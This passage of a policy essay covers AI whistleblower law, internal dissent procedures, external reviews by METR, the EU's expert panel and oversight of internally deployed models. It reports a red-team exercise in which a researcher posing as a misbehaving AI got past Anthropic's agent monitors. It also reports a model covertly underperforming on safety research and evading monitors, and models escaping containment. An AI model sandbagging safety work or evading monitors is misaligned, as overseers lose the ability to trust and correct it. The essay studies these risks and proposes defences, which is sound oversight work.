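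The argument for protecting only covered employees is that the people responsible for these risks are the best at judging them, so their reports should be better informed. Regulators do struggle with the volume of reports. Beri and Baker note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people.

Critics think the restriction leaves out too many people who might notice a problem. In *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) says the restriction excludes contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees whose own work doesn't directly address critical safety incidents. Ganz and Koch complain in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that legislators removed protection for outside evaluators at the last minute, so a confidentiality agreement could still silence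 an evaluator whose warnings the lab ignores.

The critics of the restriction have the better argument. The reasonable-cause standard already excludes poorly founded reports, whoever makes them, and the person who notices a fault is often not the person responsible for it. The restriction may matter less than the critics fear, since LawAI's commentary suggests that most employees whose work relates to safety are probably covered, though a court may have to decide who is covered.

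The Act has other weaknesses:

- It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the strictest duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions. That may have changed, but employees elsewhere might need a lawyer just to find out whether the Act applies to them.
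- Covered employees can report a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general or a federal authority, but the attorney general has no clear mandate to act if nobody has broken the law.
- The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. Employees can also sue, though Luskin finds the Act unclear about what compensation they could get.
- It doesn't explicitly protect going public, even when the danger is imminent.

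It does improve the internal channel by requiring large developers to send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern and to tell their officers and directors about reports every quarter.

Whoever receives a report must also understand it. Ganz and Koch write that in an AIWI survey of frontier lab employees, no respondent was confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They don't give the number of respondents, which could be small. By November 2025, the attorney general's office had announced that it was hiring an AI expert.

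The European Union protects a wider range of people, including contractors, job applicants and former employees, when they report possible breaches of EU law. It also protects people who go public in limited circumstances, for example when the authorities fail to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. The EU's AI Office opened a secure reporting tool in November 2025. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use it if they can't find comparable expertise at home.

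The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it was still a bill in July 2026, according to AIWI's *Publications*. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a possible danger or violation in good faith, and the danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Transformer wrote in December 2025 that new federal protections were unlikely to pass soon.

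For now, a concern reported to the federal government has to fit under an older law. For example, an employee might tell the SEC that the company hid a major risk from investors. The Justice Department offers rewards for information about certain crimes, but only if it doesn't already have that information. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) warns companies that this encourages employees to go to the government first. It may also encourage them to report before anyone who knows the system has checked whether they are right.

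### What insiders have actually raised

AIWI's *Case Studies* describes 22 cases from AI and technology companies. The whistleblower's name is public in six of them, and four of those six complained internally before going outside the company. One was Shane Jones, who warned Microsoft that its image generator could produce violent and sexual pictures, and later went to regulators and the public. The 16 anonymous cases all became public through journalists, and AIWI doesn't record how many of those insiders first tried internal channels.

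AIWI didn't classify the cases by the expertise needed to judge them. A rough classification based on its summaries looks like this:

| What it takes to judge the main complaint | Named | Anonymous | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, legal or business judgement | 3 | 13 | Meta's rules let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children; Google was building a censored search engine for China |
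| A speciality that many outsiders have | 2 | 2 | Tesla's car safety; Meta's use of a specially tuned model in public benchmarks |
| Expertise that few people have | 1 | 1 | Former OpenAI staff warning of catastrophe; OpenAI cutting safety tests from months to days |

By this count, only two of the 22 cases needed rare expertise, and those only in part, since anyone can compare days with months. Another reader might move two or three cases to a different row, but the top row would still have by far the most.

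This supports the sceptic's view that most concerns inside labs are about conduct that a sensible outsider can judge. But the cases are a biased sample, because journalists prefer stories that readers can understand. Someone who suspects a subtle training fault and can't find anyone to confirm it has little to offer a newspaper. The public learned about the accidental grading of models' reasoning, which needed rare expertise to judge, from Anthropic and OpenAI themselves.

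Beri and Baker's study has a similar bias. They drew its 30 cases, which date from 1978 to 2020, from lists of notable whistleblowers, so it leaves out people who gave up or never reported anything. Half of the whistleblowers went to someone inside the organisation first, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. The most common subjects were fraud (23%) and safety violations (20%).

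At least 90% of them had what Beri and Baker call complete knowledge, meaning they understood the general nature and extent of the wrongdoing, so they mostly had to decide whether to report it. The engineer with the faulty monitor first has to find out whether there is anything to report, and people who get stuck at that stage rarely appear in either collection. Beri and Baker suggest that a future AI whistleblower office should include advisers who could tell such people whether they have reasonable cause.

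## Whom should labs, boards and governments consult?

An employee with a concern can consult only people who are willing and allowed to talk. Organisations have more options. A lab can clear a specialist to see a secret project, its board can hire a reviewer who reports to the directors, and a government can demand documents. But they still have to choose between advisers who know the work, advisers who can see the evidence and advisers who have no stake in the answer.

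### Dissent inside the organisation

The quickest second opinion comes from a lab's own staff outside the responsible team. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic had one team criticise another's report on Claude Opus 4.6. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which labs can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to divide this work explicitly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Roughly, the people doing the risky work own the risk, and assurance means somebody else checks them. A lab must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, computing power and information.

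By 2025, few labs had promised much executive oversight of risk or internal audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, though Anthropic scored 75%. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company could have had an audit team that its policy didn't mention.

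None of this determines what happens when one specialist thinks the others are wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has a detailed procedure for that, called a differing professional opinion. An employee can use it to challenge a position the agency has already adopted. In the version set out by the NRC (2023), it works like this:

1. The employee normally tries to settle the matter informally first.
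2. They fill in a form with the agency's position, their own view and what could happen if the agency ignores it. They rate the urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. They also list the expertise needed to judge the issue, and can nominate people for the panel.
3. A programme manager screens the form within ten business days, and may spend another ten trying to broker an agreement.
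4. The agency appoints a panel, normally of three, including one of the employee's nominees. The chair can't be the employee's direct boss or that person's boss. As far as possible, nobody on the panel helped to form the disputed position.
5. The panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks the employee to agree to it. It must ignore the employee's qualifications and motives, and it can bring in experts from outside the agency.
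6. Within 75 business days, it reports in enough detail for an independent reader to follow the reasoning.
7. A senior manager decides within another 30 business days and explains the decision in writing. The panel's advice isn't binding.
8. The employee can appeal to the head of the agency's staff or, for some offices, to the commissioners.
9. The agency keeps the file for 30 years and tells its staff how the case ended. It can also publish the file.

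Labs could copy most of this. The second step is especially useful where few people can judge a concern, because it requires the person who understands the concern best to say which skills are needed to judge it and who has them. The fifth step prevents the panel from rejecting a weaker version of the concern than the one the employee raised. After a few years, the files would also give staff a set of earlier cases to compare new ones with, which they now lack.

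The procedure is weaker on independence. The manager who decides normally runs the office that produced the disputed position. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* describes a dispute over whether the Palo Verde nuclear plant could run for up to 62 days with one emergency diesel generator out of action. One of the dissenter's nominees joined the panel, but management picked the other three members, and a majority sided with management. The dissent still led to 18 observations from the panel about how the agency had handled the approvals. A lab could let the dissenter and the responsible team choose one member each and have those two choose the third.

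It was also slow. The target was 135 business days, more than six months, and the agency didn't always meet it. In March 2026 the NRC cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff who work on a case now set aside their other duties, and the agency uses a new screening tool to give more resources to issues that matter more for safety. In two pilots of a related procedure, for objections to decisions still in draft, the agency took an average of 7.5 business days, compared with 59 in the past.

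Two pilots are little evidence that faster reviews are as thorough, and the assurance that they are comes from the agency's own executive director. A lab that copied the screening tool would also need someone to rate how serious an issue is before the panel has studied it. Few people may be able to do that for a new kind of AI concern, a problem the NRC mostly doesn't have. It would be safer to send a concern to the full panel whenever the screener and the dissenter disagree about how serious it is.

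### External reviewers with access

A panel of employees cannot dispel the suspicion that its members all want the company to do well. In 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe. In that review, METR criticized the staff survey behind the argument. The review's appendix records the terms on which METR worked.

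| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Anthropic gave a small team at METR an unpublished document with some of its evidence |
| 25 March | METR sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements |
| 14 April | METR sent a draft of the review |
| 27 April | METR sent two final versions, one on the report as it stood and one on the report with the corrections it expected |
| 8 May | METR published both |

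The review took just over seven weeks, from the first documents to the final drafts. The unpublished document included Anthropic's internal review of its own report, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI progress, and the survey questions. METR could discuss all this with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It also had material from the previous review, for which Anthropic had shared an unredacted version of its sabotage report and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

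METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked the review before publication. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. It could also have removed sensitive passages, in which case METR could have told readers that something was missing, but Anthropic made no redactions.

A veto limits how much readers can learn from reviews, even if the lab never uses it. Suppose outsiders write ten reviews of a lab's safety claims, six favourable and four unfavourable, and the lab blocks three of the unfavourable ones. The public then sees six favourable reviews out of seven, or 86%, when the true share is 60%. Readers who know about the veto but not how often the lab uses it can't correct for this. METR, however, could tell people throughout that it was doing a review, so they would have noticed if none had appeared. Anthropic also let METR publish the finding that the report's evidence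 was inadequate, which is a good sign about how it treated this particular review.

METR also said it lacked expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and it didn't review the sections of Anthropic's report on chemical and biological weapons. The review covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but Anthropic had already described the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview in April, before the review appeared.

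METR said it wanted future agreements to let a company remove sensitive details but not block a review. It got similar terms in a larger project that overlapped with the Anthropic review. That project, a pilot study described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could act against their developers' wishes. The four companies let METR test internal models and read the models' chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which unpublished evidence METR could disclose. In a thread that Backlist reposted as *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR said the companies had no editorial control over the public report.

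These terms let a company keep a fact confidential without controlling the conclusion. A company could still hold back the one fact that would have persuaded readers. METR partly addresses this by stating that it left out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any omissions it discloses in the report. Readers have to take METR's word for that, but METR has less reason to mislead them than the companies do.

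METR also had a researcher work inside Anthropic for several weeks with access to internal systems. The researcher acted as a misbehaving AI and tried to get past the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thought evading them would be very hard for the models of the time. A reviewer could not have learned this from reading a risk report. However, a reviewer who works among a lab's staff for weeks may come to share their assumptions, so it would be sensible to send a different person next time.

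### The EU's panel of 60

The EU has tried to secure independent advice by law. On 1 June 2026 it appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 experts, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Most members are academics. The panel includes Miles Brundage, who led the proposal for auditing labs, and Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix, who wrote for the testing group Apollo Research about the oversight of internal models.

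The panel's strongest power is to issue a "qualified alert". It can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the EU, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. It can also use an alert to point out a model that seems powerful enough for the AI Act's stricter rules. The process is set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

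1. Any member can start preparing an alert without waiting for the AI Office to ask.
2. A majority of the panel has to approve it, which means 31 people if all 60 seats are filled.
3. The panel sends the alert through a secure system, with the facts, its reasons and a contact at the company.
4. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. If it asks for more information, the two weeks don't start until it gets an answer.
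5. If it acts, the Commission can demand documents, test the model or ask the company to take measures. Otherwise it closes the alert.

The panel had probably not issued an alert by late November 2026, since the Commission's accounts of its work mention none. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would rely on alerts for a year, until it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. But the panel didn't exist for the first ten months of that period.

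So far the panel has had more influence through questions. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control, then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to say when models had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. It is unclear what the Commission can do with the answers. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubt about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

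The panel can request unpublished documents if at least a third of its members agree. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If a company hands over documents, only the member leading the task and the appointed contributors, normally two, may see them. That protects trade secrets, but up to 57 members might have to vote on an alert without seeing the main evidence for it. They would be in much the same position as the director with a background in finance, although they would know more about AI. The three who have seen the documents could help by writing down which of their conclusions depend on the confidential parts.

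Panel members can't work for an AI company, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their two-year term. This rule excludes the people with the most recent experience of training frontier models. Former employees can join, as Brundage did, but they no longer see their old colleagues' work. At least four fifths of the members must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, although most frontier labs are American. The panel has two American members.

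Keeping lab employees off the panel probably does little harm when the concern is a broken promise or a badly designed evaluation. But when the concern is a training fault, like the one that let graders read models' reasoning, it could leave the panel with nobody who knows how quickly such faults change a model at full scale. The panel can hold hearings with lab employees, but it must publish who took part and what it concluded, so an engineer with confidential knowledge is unlikely to say much. It would be better to let current lab staff declare their interests and answer technical questions privately, without giving them a vote.

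### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test models themselves. In late 2024, when the US center was called the US AI Safety Institute, the two jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The tests covered biology and cyberattacks, where METR says it lacks expertise. Governments can also bring in weapons specialists with security clearance, whom a lab or charity couldn't easily hire.

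The institutes depend on labs' agreement for much of their access, so a lab could offer them a finished model without disclosing an internal one. They also differ in size, and the British institute was by far the larger in the 2025 count of safety researchers. A government with no such body could reasonably consult the British one, but it would be relying on another country's judgement of what is dangerous and what is safe to share.

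### Models that officials don't know about

A regulator may have good advisers and legal powers and still not know what to ask about. When a company sells a model, customers, journalists and researchers soon find out what it does. A model that only employees use leaves no such traces. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call the result a circular problem, because officials need information to begin oversight but could get the information only through oversight. They compared four laws and proposals as of January 2026:

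| Law | What officials would learn about an internal model | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The lab's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents | A detailed report on the model, unless the lab puts it on the market |
| California's SB 53 | A summary of risks every three months, and incidents within 15 days | The test data behind the summary, and any way to verify it |
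| New York's RAISE Act | Similar summaries, incidents within 72 hours, and a register of developers | A register of the developers' internal models |
| Proposed federal act | Code, data and weights, if officials ask for them | A reason to investigate a company whose models are purely internal |

Officials can't discover an internal model by themselves, but they can ask about models they have never heard of. The Commission didn't need to know of each breach of containment to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about all of them. A law could likewise require a lab to list every model it uses internally that took more than a certain amount of computing to train. A lab could leave one out, but lying to a regulator is riskier than staying silent, and employees who knew might report it.

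A list would still need checking. An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. It asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. Computing use is a promising place to start because a very large training run needs a data centre and a lot of electricity, which leave records outside the lab's control. But checking computing use would reveal little about small changes to an existing model, and these could be just as dangerous.

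Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) recommended that each lab set up an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team to supervise decisions about using a new model internally and enforce rules on who could use it and for what. Before internal use began, the lab would describe the model's abilities, tests and safeguards in a document shared with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. In return, governments might offer better security or access to energy.

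This would give officials something specific to ask about before a lab's staff had used the model for months. Whether the board's judgement would be independent depends on who sits on it. If all its members report to the chief executive, it would add little. It would be much more useful with one or two outsiders who have full access and the right to record their disagreement.

### AI models as reviewers

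A lab can also consult an AI model. In the example of the faulty monitor, a model could read all 2,000 skipped sessions overnight and list every action that looked odd, while an engineer might read a few dozen. A model can also explain unfamiliar code to a specialist from another field, or a technical dispute to the board. If the model runs on the lab's own computers, no additional person learns the secret.

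*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) gives a serious reason for caution. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect this. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

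A model could readily look for a bug in a monitor but do worse work when the lab asks it whether a training run was safe. That poor work would look the same as an honest failure to find a problem.

A lab can test whether a model does worse at safety investigations than at routine debugging. It could insert 40 known faults into old training records and ask the model to find them twice, once as routine debugging and once as a safety investigation. If the model found 30 when debugging and 20 when investigating safety, the lab would know not to trust it with safety investigations. The test has to look like real work, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

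In the meantime, a lab can rely on an AI reviewer much more for raising a concern than for dismissing one. If the reviewer points to a line of code that sends the reasoning to a grader, an engineer can check that line, but a report that it found nothing gives the engineer nothing specific to check.

Asking many copies of the same model doesn't help much. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, which is only a guess, 100 copies are about as informative as 1.1 independent judges. A model from another company would add more, but the lab would have to send its secrets to a competitor. The lab can avoid that by running a downloadable model on its own machines. Such a model is also a better choice than the lab's latest model when the concern is about that latest model.

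### Which adviser for which question?

The arrangements compare roughly like this:

| | Expertise | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal panel | Often the best on the lab's own systems | Full, if the lab clears the members | Low, since they share an employer |
| Invited reviewer, such as METR | Strong on testing models, patchy elsewhere | What the lab agrees to share | Good, but weaker if the lab has a veto |
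| EU Scientific Panel | Broad, with no current lab staff | Through the Commission, and only for a few members | High towards the labs |
| Government institute | Testing, with weapons specialists on call | Partly dependent on the lab's agreement | Good towards the labs, less so towards ministers |
| AI model | Wide and fast, but uneven | Anything the lab gives it | Low if the lab trained it |

For a training fault, a lab would do best to start with its own specialists and then ask an outside reviewer to check their reasoning, as OpenAI did with Redwood Research. For a concern about bioweapons, it should consult a government institute early, because its own staff and METR may not know enough.

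Most of what a board hears comes from managers who want its approval, so it should choose the reviewer itself and receive the report before management can edit it. Zvi thought that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust should at least request an external review of the company's next risk report. Governments are best placed to demand evidence that labs would rather not share, but they may need outside experts to interpret it.

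### Getting more out of a few experts

If only five people can judge a concern, how the lab asks them matters a lot. The most senior person can speak first in a meeting, while a simple survey gives the one person who knows something no way to tell the others.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the American institute RAND developed in the 1950s, avoids both problems. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons. A coordinator then sends everyone the answers and reasons without names, and each expert can revise their answer. After two or three rounds, the coordinator reports the final answers, including any remaining disagreement.

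Anthropic could have done this with its survey of 16 employees. All 16 would have learned that five people had given more worrying answers, and why, and the other 11 would have had the same chance as the five to change their minds. A second round would probably take a day or two. People might move towards the majority view just because it is the majority view, so the lab should publish the first answers alongside the last.

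Delphi gives good and bad forecasters equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that gives better ones more. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the organiser knows and they don't. For each question they give a low, a middle and a high number, which they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of exceeding the truth. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall below a good expert's low number about once, between the low and middle numbers about nine times, between the middle and high numbers about nine times, and above the high number about once.

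Cooke's calibration score measures how well the real pattern fits:

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 > 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four parts, and *p* is the share expected in each (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). The score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A second score measures information and is higher when the expert's ranges are narrow. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores.

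Suppose three specialists estimate how many of a model's remarks about bad goals a training fault has removed. The information scores here are invented.

| | Truth below range, in lower half, in upper half, above range | Calibration | Information | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 51% | 20% of remarks |
| Expert B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.2 | 48% | 12% |
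| Expert C | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 1% | 1% |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges and sounds the most certain, but the true value fell outside those ranges 8 times in 20, when it should have done so twice. The simple average of the three estimates is 11%, but it rises to 16% with Cooke's weights because C gets almost no weight.

Labs are unusually well placed to write the test questions because they have thousands of unpublished experiments. They could ask, for example, how much a monitorability score fell in a run that the experts haven't seen. But the questions must resemble the real one. Someone who predicts ordinary test scores well may know little about hidden goals, and the method would then give a large weight to the wrong person. Researchers have also disputed how much better Cooke's weights do than a simple average on new questions, so it would be sensible to report both results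 and investigate any large difference.

Neither method helps if all the experts share a mistake. If every specialist at a lab has misunderstood what the graders could see, three rounds of Delphi will still produce the wrong answer.

### Secrets and delays

Every extra adviser is another person who could leak a secret, and a lab can't take a secret back once it is out. Some information, such as the full recipe for training a model, shouldn't go to 60 people, however distinguished. But advisers rarely need the recipe. OpenAI let outsiders compare its experiments with its real training without revealing the size of either, and Anthropic didn't need to remove anything from METR's critical public review of unpublished evidence. An adviser who does need a secret can read it on the lab's premises and leave without a copy.

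The objection about delay is stronger, because a competitor may release a model within those seven weeks. However, METR had a list of its disagreements ready after 19 days, and a lab that mainly wants to know what it got wrong could act on such a list without waiting for a polished review. The lab could also send reviewers the evidence while its own staff are still writing the risk report.

Most decisions wouldn't need any of this. Nuclear News reports that the NRC makes thousands of decisions a year and that staff use the formal dissent procedures for about ten or fewer. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which wanted the agency to work faster, recommended keeping the procedures but scaling the response to an issue's importance for safety. A lab could do the same, allowing a day for a small concern and several weeks for one that could affect whether the lab should use a model at all.

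How the lab uses the model during those weeks matters more than how long the review takes. If the lab goes on using the model as before, managers gain from a slow review, and if it stops all work, a single mistaken objection becomes very expensive. A reasonable compromise is to set the reviewers a deadline and run the model with fewer permissions and closer monitoring until they answer. If they miss the deadline, the restrictions should stay until somebody senior lifts them in writing and gives a reason. In an emergency, such as a model attacking another company's systems, the lab should shut the model down first and consult people afterwards.
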